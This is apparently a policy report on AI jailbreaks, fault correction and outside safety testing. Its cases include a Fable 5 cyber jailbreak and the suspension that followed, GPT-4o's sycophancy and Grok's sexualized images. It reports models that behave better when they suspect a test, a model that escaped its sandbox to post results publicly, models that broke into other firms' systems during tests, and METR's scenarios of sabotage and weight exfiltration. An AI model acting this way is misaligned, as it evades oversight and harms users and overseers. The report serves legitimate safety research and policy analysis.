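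OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, yet one day after the Commission's powers began, Gleave and Barton-Cooper described NDAs in the companies' bounty programs that could keep findings secret indefinitely. If bounty participants count as independent evaluators under the Code, those terms conflict with the 30-day limit. The companies could argue that the limit does not apply because participants are private contractors. If that argument held, the companies could comply with the Code while most people who find a dangerous biology jailbreak would still have to sign an NDA or go without an official channel for reporting it.

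## What happens after a fault is found

A developer that receives a report of a fault can dispute the finding, as Anthropic did with the first public jailbreak claims about Fable 5. It can also patch a safeguard, restrict who may use the model, roll back to an earlier version, or suspend the model. These last four responses work properly only if the developer controls the copies people use.

| Response | Model on the developer's servers | Weights people have downloaded |
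|---|---|---|
| Dispute the finding | Possible | Possible |
| Patch a safeguard | Protects all users at once | Reaches only people who choose to download a new version |
| Restrict users | Possible if the developer can tell users apart | Not possible |
| Roll back | Possible if the developer has kept the old version | Not possible |
| Suspend or recall | Possible within hours | Not possible |

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends that US officials match their response to the risk. The options it lists range from patching a single jailbreak, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. The think tank published it on June 26, two weeks after officials had gone from a first warning about Fable 5 to cutting off public access in about a day.

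### Fable 5's first three weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of partners could use. That week, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models were a concern, not just Anthropic's.

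It is unclear whether Amazon began testing on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

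On Friday, June 12, the government told Anthropic to take both models down. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, because US rules treat giving them access as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, the software developer Willison (2026) published a log from a script that repeatedly sent requests to Fable 5, which began to fail at 9:59 p.m.

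On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Herrera and Nolan reported on the evening of June 18 that nobody yet knew how the models would come back, although some accounts date the return to that day.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Few outsiders had read Amazon's report when the public argument began. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused their first request, but they got it to help indirectly, through several manual steps. This produced scripts for testing whether repairs to the code worked. Moussouris said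 in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the report did not discuss any new flaws in real software.

She thought she was the only outside expert who had read it. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, also described its contents to the Wall Street Journal. According to GeekWire, Morris said that Fable 5 had found flaws in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information."

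Anthropic's account changed during June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, Anthropic said it had seen the technique identify a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. On June 30, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had given the same task to at least eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration.

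These comparisons concern how much harm the jailbreak could do, not whether the safeguards worked. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of blocked uses that includes exploit development among the high-risk activities the filters should stop. Finding flaws that other models can already find is in a lower-risk group, which the filters only partly block. Anthropic called Amazon's result a borderline case involving only routine defensive work, and Moussouris denied that it was a bypass at all. Her argument is about what a good safeguard should allow. The researchers had still found a minor jailbreak by Anthropic's own broad definition, because they got help that Fable 5 had first refused.

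### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. An official made a similar complaint in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Sources close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and received no details in the first call.

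Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Moussouris's description of the Amazon report contradicts this, but she did not describe the other companies' findings, so one of them may have found something worse. Anthropic said on June 12 that, as far as it knew, the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

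The administration had a better argument for caution. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and a method that works on known flaws might also work on unknown ones. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level. On this view, the danger lay in what Fable 5 might do on harder tasks, so it was not enough for Anthropic to show that weaker models could do the easier ones. Officials could have checked by trying the method on harder tasks. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the government ran its own tests, but gives no results. Without them, it is hard to tell whether officials had evidence of a serious danger or only a reasonable worry.

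Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Its complaint about the standard is fair, since the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Officials could reply that they had wanted a repair or a pause, not a perfect model. One source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to do either.

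Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Many used such models in their own defensive work, so they had relevant experience but also a reason to want Fable 5 back. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter adds little evidence about what the report showed.

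Everyone who had seen the report had some interest in the dispute. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. The administration was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's use of its models. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and might invest up to $20 billion more, so damaging the company would cost it money. That makes Amazon's warning more credible, although it also sells cloud services to the government. Anthropic had chosen Moussouris to read the report. She said the company was not paying her, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticizing.

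### The patch and what it cost

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they went through the problem with several agencies. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further changes, which the heads of the agencies gradually approved.

The main repair was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, but Anthropic's post does not.) In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure measures how well the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report, not variations designed to get around it. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that experts often find such variations.

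Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI had rejected the first fixes. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed. But neither is as good as a published result from CAISI would be, because the official is unnamed and was defending the order, and Anthropic wanted it lifted.

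The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. After Fable 5's return, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this one had, because coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She had also written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior. Anthropic did block the specific technique, but with the kind of drawback she had predicted.

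Part of that burden was temporary. Fable 5.1 allows searches for flaws that Fable 5 blocked, and according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber filters. Customers could now openly request much of the help that Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get, but the exploit demonstration would still be blocked. Anthropic may have loosened the rule because its filters had become more precise, or because it had always considered this work low-risk. Either reason makes it harder to argue that flaw-finding alone had justified a worldwide suspension three months earlier.

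### Faults that ordinary users find

Amazon's researchers were looking for a way past the safeguards. Ordinary users instead find faults that appear often in normal use. They tend to post these faults publicly at once, and other people can see the same faults without special skill.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic (too quick to flatter users and agree with them). Users shared examples of the model praising bad ideas and encouraging unwise decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback was a suitable fix because the previous version was less sycophantic. Rollbacks are a poor fix for most jailbreaks because older models can usually be jailbroken too. They help mainly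 when the older model is less capable.

OpenAI explained afterward that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. None of the scored tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, which users noticed within two days.

xAI took longer to deal with a fault in Grok. From late December 2025, users of the social network X got Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in revealing clothes. The results were public because Grok posted them as replies. On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but left the fault in place. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from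 editing pictures of real people in this way, for paying customers as well.

Reuters reporters then tested the fix by sending Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and telling it that the people shown had not consented. On February 3, Reuters reported that Grok had produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in a first round and for 29 of 43 in a second. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped making such images, but its chatbot still made them in private conversations. Users had exposed the original fault, but it took deliberate testing to show that the fix covered only the public part of the service.

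### How long a correction takes

The time to correction depends on whether a fault counts as corrected when people can no longer trigger it or when the developer has a working repair. For Fable 5, the first happened three days after launch and the second 22 days after launch.

| Fault | Who found it | First step to limit it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Users | 2 days after the update | Rollback complete after about 4 days |
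| Fable 5's cyber jailbreak | Amazon's researchers | Suspension 3 days after launch | Return with a patch 22 days after launch |
| Grok's sexualized images | Users, then Reuters | About two weeks after the first wave | Still possible in the chatbot after the announced fix |
| Grok universal jailbreak, reported October 2025 | An independent tester | None known | Only an automated reply by August 2026 |

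xAI may have acted on Barton-Cooper's report without telling anyone. Outsiders can measure a correction only if the developer announces it or someone repeats the test.

A fast response can also disrupt users' work, which the table doesn't show. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o with little loss to its users. Suspending Fable 5 stopped the reported technique immediately but also stopped all legitimate work with the model. The slower repair was less disruptive for most users, though some programmers' harmless requests now triggered the filter.

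### What decides the response

The severity of a fault alone does not explain the response to it. Amazon's narrow jailbreak led to all users losing access to a model, while Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak, which apparently produced guidance on a chemical weapon, led to no known action. Severity explains more if it includes what officials feared Fable 5 could do, but such fear depends on the model's reputation as well as on the fault.

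Publicity helps explain the other two corrections, since OpenAI and xAI both acted after many people had seen the fault for themselves. It cannot explain the order against Anthropic, because Amazon took its findings to officials privately. A hacker had publicly claimed that same week to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic had simply disputed the claim. Amazon's report had more effect because its chief executive could take it to the Treasury secretary within hours, which hardly any independent tester could do.

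That warning led to a suspension because the Commerce Department could threaten Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties. The company complied but disagreed with the order. It is unclear whether a court would have upheld it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written export law for models that people use through an API. Governments also put pressure on xAI over Grok's images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation.

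Anthropic's poor relations with the government probably made a harsh response more likely. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organization it linked to China's ruling party had access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic says it withdrew that access without any such threat. The NSA had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the June order was partly a response to suspected Chinese access, though Anthropic says officials did not raise this with the company. If these reports are right, Amazon's finding gave officials an occasion to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

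Sacks denied that the earlier dispute with the Pentagon had played any part. Some evidence suggests that the administration was not only retaliating against Anthropic. In early July, OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House, was also holding back GPT-5.6 while it discussed the release with officials, according to Axios. That fits the claim that the government wanted to check any model at the level of Mythos. But GPT-5.6 was not yet generally available, and delaying a release is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already rely on.

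Anthropic has since promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them, and share its fixes for officials to test. These steps may help officials and developers agree on the facts before anyone sets a deadline. But they are voluntary, and the Commerce Department could still issue another order over a jailbreak that scores low on Anthropic's severity scale.

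## What access before release adds

If Amazon's researchers had found their jailbreak before June 9, Anthropic could have added its new classifier without taking Fable 5 away from people who were already using it. Testing before release gives a developer that chance. Testers also often get kinds of access before release that customers never get, although developers could grant most of them after release too.

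### What chosen testers can receive

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during development) and some of the company's own test results. Teams working on biology and hacking tested the model with and without its safeguards, and several groups could read its reasoning. The table lists the main kinds of access that testers receive or have asked for, each with a safety claim that outsiders cannot confirm without it.

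| Access | What the tester gets | A claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | The model without its filters, or a helpful-only version | The model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon |
| Reasoning traces | Everything the model writes before it answers | The model behaved well in a test without mentioning in its reasoning that it was a test |
| Checkpoints | Versions from different stages of training | Safety training removed a tendency to deceive that earlier versions had |
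| Internal documents | Unpublished results and methods | None of the developer's own tests crossed its danger threshold |
| Staff interviews | Employees' accounts of how the company works | Staff follow the rules for using unreleased models |
| Model internals | The activity inside the model as it works | The model does not recognize tests without saying so |

An outsider without this access can still sometimes refute such a claim, for example by jailbreaking the public model and getting real help with a weapon.

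For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model. The experts then scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice, compared with an expert like themselves. These scores are informed guesses, and a trial in which novices attempt the work would measure the effect more directly.

Internal documents are most useful when a test is too expensive to repeat. For the launch of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether an attacker could raise its capabilities to the High threshold in areas such as biology or hacking. Few outsiders could have run that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and test records with reviewers. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their advice, and published which recommendations it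 had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The reviewers had much better documents than a document review usually provides, but they still relied on the records OpenAI gave them.

Interviews with employees help assessors check claims about a company's conduct. For example, testing GPT-6 Astra cannot show whether OpenAI's staff followed the restrictions on the model's early internal use, but employees would know. OpenAI's guidance for outside testers lists interviews as evidence an assessment can use.

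### Reading a model's reasoning and internals

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the answers looked sound, and only the reasoning suggested that the model had recognized it was being tested in 52% of the samples where high scores might have had consequences.

To find out whether such a suspicion changes what a model does, a tester has to edit the model's reasoning and let it continue. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Removing the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Deleting text could disturb a model in other ways, but inserting it had the opposite effect, which suggests that the suspicion itself made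 o3 behave better. A tester with black-box access would have measured 13.2% and underestimated o3's rate without the suspicion by almost half.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten recognition in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% for written recognition. If the method is accurate and the two groups do not overlap, someone who read only the reasoning would have missed about nine in ten cases of recognition. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to being tested, in this model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behavior became more common.

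Anthropic ran these tests on its own models. Apollo wants outside testers to get the same tools whenever a developer has relied on them, unless the developer can show that an alternative works equally well. Apollo is a testing organization and would benefit from this, but its argument does not depend on who runs the tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, good results from black-box tests are weak evidence of how it acts in ordinary use.

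### What only early timing gives

A developer could keep a helpful-only version, old checkpoints and internal records available to testers for years after a release. It could also let them read the reasoning and internal activity of a model that is already public. Signatories to the EU Code are expected to provide some of this access.

Only testing before release gives a developer the chance to act on a weakness before the public has the model. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI reports that the jailbreak also worked when the model carried out tasks over many turns. An expert with an ordinary account might have found a similar weakness after launch, but so might an attacker. OpenAI learned of the jailbreak from the institute rather than through misuse, and could then strengthen its safeguards. However, the institute could not confirm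 that the repair worked.

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. It also matters for capability claims. If testers find that a model is better at hacking than its developer thought, the developer can strengthen the filters or limit the release to vetted customers. If they found this after a public release, people would mostly be learning about a risk they had already been exposed to.

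### Short windows and unfinished models

Early testers often have little time. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who had Claude Opus 4.6 collect them from system cards and testers' reports, then checked some by hand. Many developers do not disclose how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical.

| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
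|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. All six windows are shorter than 20 business days, the EU Code's example of enough time for most tests. The AI Security Institute had less time for Opus 4.6 than the one to two weeks it estimates for its quickest round, although that estimate includes writing the report.

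Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Declining was more useful to readers than a rushed result would have been, but it meant that Anthropic released the model without Apollo's judgment.

The time between a test and the release matters too. METR received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release. A developer can tighten a filter in six days but would struggle to retrain and retest a model without delaying the release.

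More time can also make a failure more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card includes hacking tests by the security company Irregular, CAISI and the AI Security Institute. GPT-5.5 failed one of the institute's simulations, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had yet completed. According to The Decoder, it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems it had to get through first, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack the control system itself. With more time, testers might start a model past such an obstacle and test the later steps separately.

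The tested version may also differ from the one the public gets. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. If a developer trains the model further or changes its filters after the test, an outsider's result may no longer hold. Developers can reduce this problem by also giving testers the final candidate, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or by repeating the tests themselves, though readers then have to trust the developer's account of the final version. The Future of Life Institute found that outside groups gave Anthropic summaries of their findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare with its own results for early and final versions.

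Even extensive testing leaves gaps. Despite all the attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, people reported jailbreaks within days of its release. Anthropic had to build a new classifier to block the technique Amazon reported, so the earlier testing had not led to an adequate defense against it.

### Who chooses the testers and approves their reports

Anyone with an account can test a public model, but a developer decides who sees an unreleased one. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. A tester may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The developer can also choose a friendly tester, or one that lacks the skill to find the most serious faults.

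The Future of Life Institute gathered the terms that companies offered in 2025, mostly from their answers to a survey.

| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than two weeks, up to three | Helpful-only or base model | After company review for pre-release work |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three weeks, up to five | Black-box, with filters off | Company staff write the reports |
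| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base model | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model | Without approval after release |

xAI reported the longest access but did not name its testers, so nobody can judge their skill or ask them what they found. Google DeepMind did not name its testers either. Z.ai named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry. Good terms on paper are therefore weak evidence of good testing.

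Contracts can also restrict what testers say. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. One requires testers to get written approval before they publish research, and treats the outputs of non-public models, including unreleased versions and snapshots, as confidential. Helpful-only versions normally never become public, so results that require special access are also the hardest to publish. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for longer. Testers who independently test the released model can publish without approval.

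OpenAI says it reviews testers' reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved detailed reports from METR, Apollo and Irregular. These show that useful criticism can pass the review, but not how often the company asked for changes or whether any tester gave up on publishing.

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this access secure. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and identified seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work is over. Google, which has an interest in protecting its own models, supported the study. The researchers propose matching security measures to the kind of access rather than shutting testers out. They also note that the field has no agreed meaning for the "sufficient access" that the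 EU Code promises. Until it has one, a developer can give testers very little access and still say that it was enough. Apollo suggests that testers could do the most sensitive work in isolated facilities.

### Harm before a model is public

Even testing before release can come too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay METR published in January 2025, argues that a model can do harm while only the company that built it is using it. An AI agent doing research inside the company could sabotage the work, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training. If outsiders test the model only shortly before public release, they would miss any harm it had already done.

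METR compares this with work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security long before anyone deploys a product. It adds that a company developing a model in secret puts the public at risk without their knowledge or consent. The argument depends on models being able to do such things and inclined to try. That assumption was more speculative in early 2025 than it is now, when agents do a growing share of AI companies' research.

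OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5 ended after broad internal use of the model had begun, but xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that they finished their external tests before such use began. If these answers are accurate, companies can test earlier when they choose to, although even these earlier tests miss harm during training.

For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. According to Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report*, one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining they were a malicious version of Claude and looking for a way to run AI agents there without permission.

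No customer could have done this work, because it concerned the company's computers and staff as much as the model. But METR's independence was limited. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its own unpublished evidence METR could make public. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the omitted evidence would change their assessment.

Tests can also cause harm. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. In Meta's case, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), a configuration mistake by Irregular, the outside company involved in the test, gave the Muse Spark 1.1 model unintended internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability. Testing hacking skill before release is still worthwhile, but testers who work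 with a model before its safeguards are ready also have to contain it.

### What the US government has arranged

The US government tests models before release under agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities and announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also cover tests after release and work in classified facilities.

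President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a separate process for models with strong hacking abilities. It has three main parts.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
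- Developers and officials may together choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that takes part could offer much less. The period comes before the limited release to partners, which should leave more time before the public gets the model. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models.

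In practice, developers may find it difficult to refuse. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think participation could become nearly mandatory because companies that stay out risk scrutiny and reputational damage. They also note that the administration had considered a 90-day review period. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls against Fable 5, which showed that it had other ways to pressure a developer.

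The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes having federally funded research centers assess the models instead, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. This would allow an independent check and keep the benchmark secret from attackers, but it would take longer.

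The administration finished the details of the hacking tests in early August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had not published the framework as of September 10, so outsiders could not tell what it meant for a model to have gone through the tests.

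On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by their boards. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The CAISI agreements, the executive order's framework and the accord all depend on companies choosing to cooperate.

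Access also depends on relations between governments. The US administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It has since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarized on October 12 in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If developers had followed such a request earlier in the year, the testers who found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would not have had access to those models before release.

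CAISI has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead the center to soften its findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more influence and money.

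The center published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but by August members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped. While it publishes no reports, the public can learn what it finds in American models mainly from the developers' own system cards.

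## Can testing after release replace access before it?

If outside tests after release worked as well as tests before it, nobody would have to negotiate early access, and useful models might reach people sooner. The argument for relying on the later tests needs five premises:

1. The public model is the system that the safety claim is about.
2. Enough capable outsiders will test it.
3. They will find serious faults before anyone uses those faults to do serious harm.
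4. The developer can then correct the faults.
5. Developers tell the truth because they expect outsiders to expose false claims.

Each premise is true of some claims and some releases, but the argument works only where all five are true together.

### Who defends release and later correction

OpenAI and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have defended parts of this argument, but none of them has made all of it.

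OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing steadily stronger models and learning from how people use each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of AI progress. If dangerous abilities arrive in a sudden jump, developers should treat today's models with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, an early model it initially held back. If progress is gradual, developers can make the next model safer by studying the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's release, replied that the caution over GPT-2 was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the document in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions.

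In the same document, OpenAI expects that it may have to limit some future models to trusted users or controlled settings.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved during limited use by staff in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that tests before deployment "remain essential" but miss some behaviors. This supports learning from use under close supervision, but because only OpenAI's staff had the model, it does not show that the public can do the testing.

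OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the case more strongly in November 2026. He said the only known way to make AI safe is to confront reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times story. Yet two days earlier, OpenAI had announced it was bringing in outside researchers to assess its models.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that checks made in advance suit AI poorly for a different reason, which is that it is hard to identify risks before people use a model. They also think that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or running a fraud. They would therefore put the main defenses elsewhere, such as in email filters, secure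 software and controls on dangerous materials. This approach, which they call resilience, depends less on finding faults in models than the replacement argument does.

In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose giving governments broad control over which models companies can release. But they accept that voluntary evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

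Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on public products. They say companies have legitimate reasons to keep some safety details confidential, so outsiders who see only what a company publishes and sells cannot tell whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Bommasani and colleagues recommend both outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm after release, because even perfectly designed policies would not prevent every bad outcome.

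### Is the public model the right thing to test?

Customers can test a claim about a public model's safeguards on the exact system the claim describes, whereas testers with access before release may have only an unfinished checkpoint.

Customers are much less able to test claims about dangerous abilities, which filters can hide, or about what happens inside the company. In one internal test, OpenAI's long-running model was told to post its results only to the company's chat system. Instead, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public code-sharing website. This did no harm, but the model had acted on the outside world before any customer could test it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

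For a model whose worst misuse is mild, a defender of the premise could reasonably reply that hidden abilities do not matter as long as the filters keep customers from using them. For a more dangerous model, that reply makes public safety depend on filters that experts have repeatedly bypassed. It also does not cover staff who use the model without those filters, or anyone who steals the weights.

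### Will enough capable people test it?

Famous models attract testers quickly. Three security companies reported jailbreaks of GPT-5 within a day of its release, and FAR.AI published its attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro less than a week after the weights came out. As the California report noted, far more people are willing to test models than any developer could employ.

But these volunteers choose what to test, and they tend to choose work that is cheap, permitted and likely to attract attention. That rules out most reruns of a developer's safety tests and most work on biological weapons. A less popular model may get no serious testing at all, and readers cannot easily tell it apart from a model that withstood many attacks.

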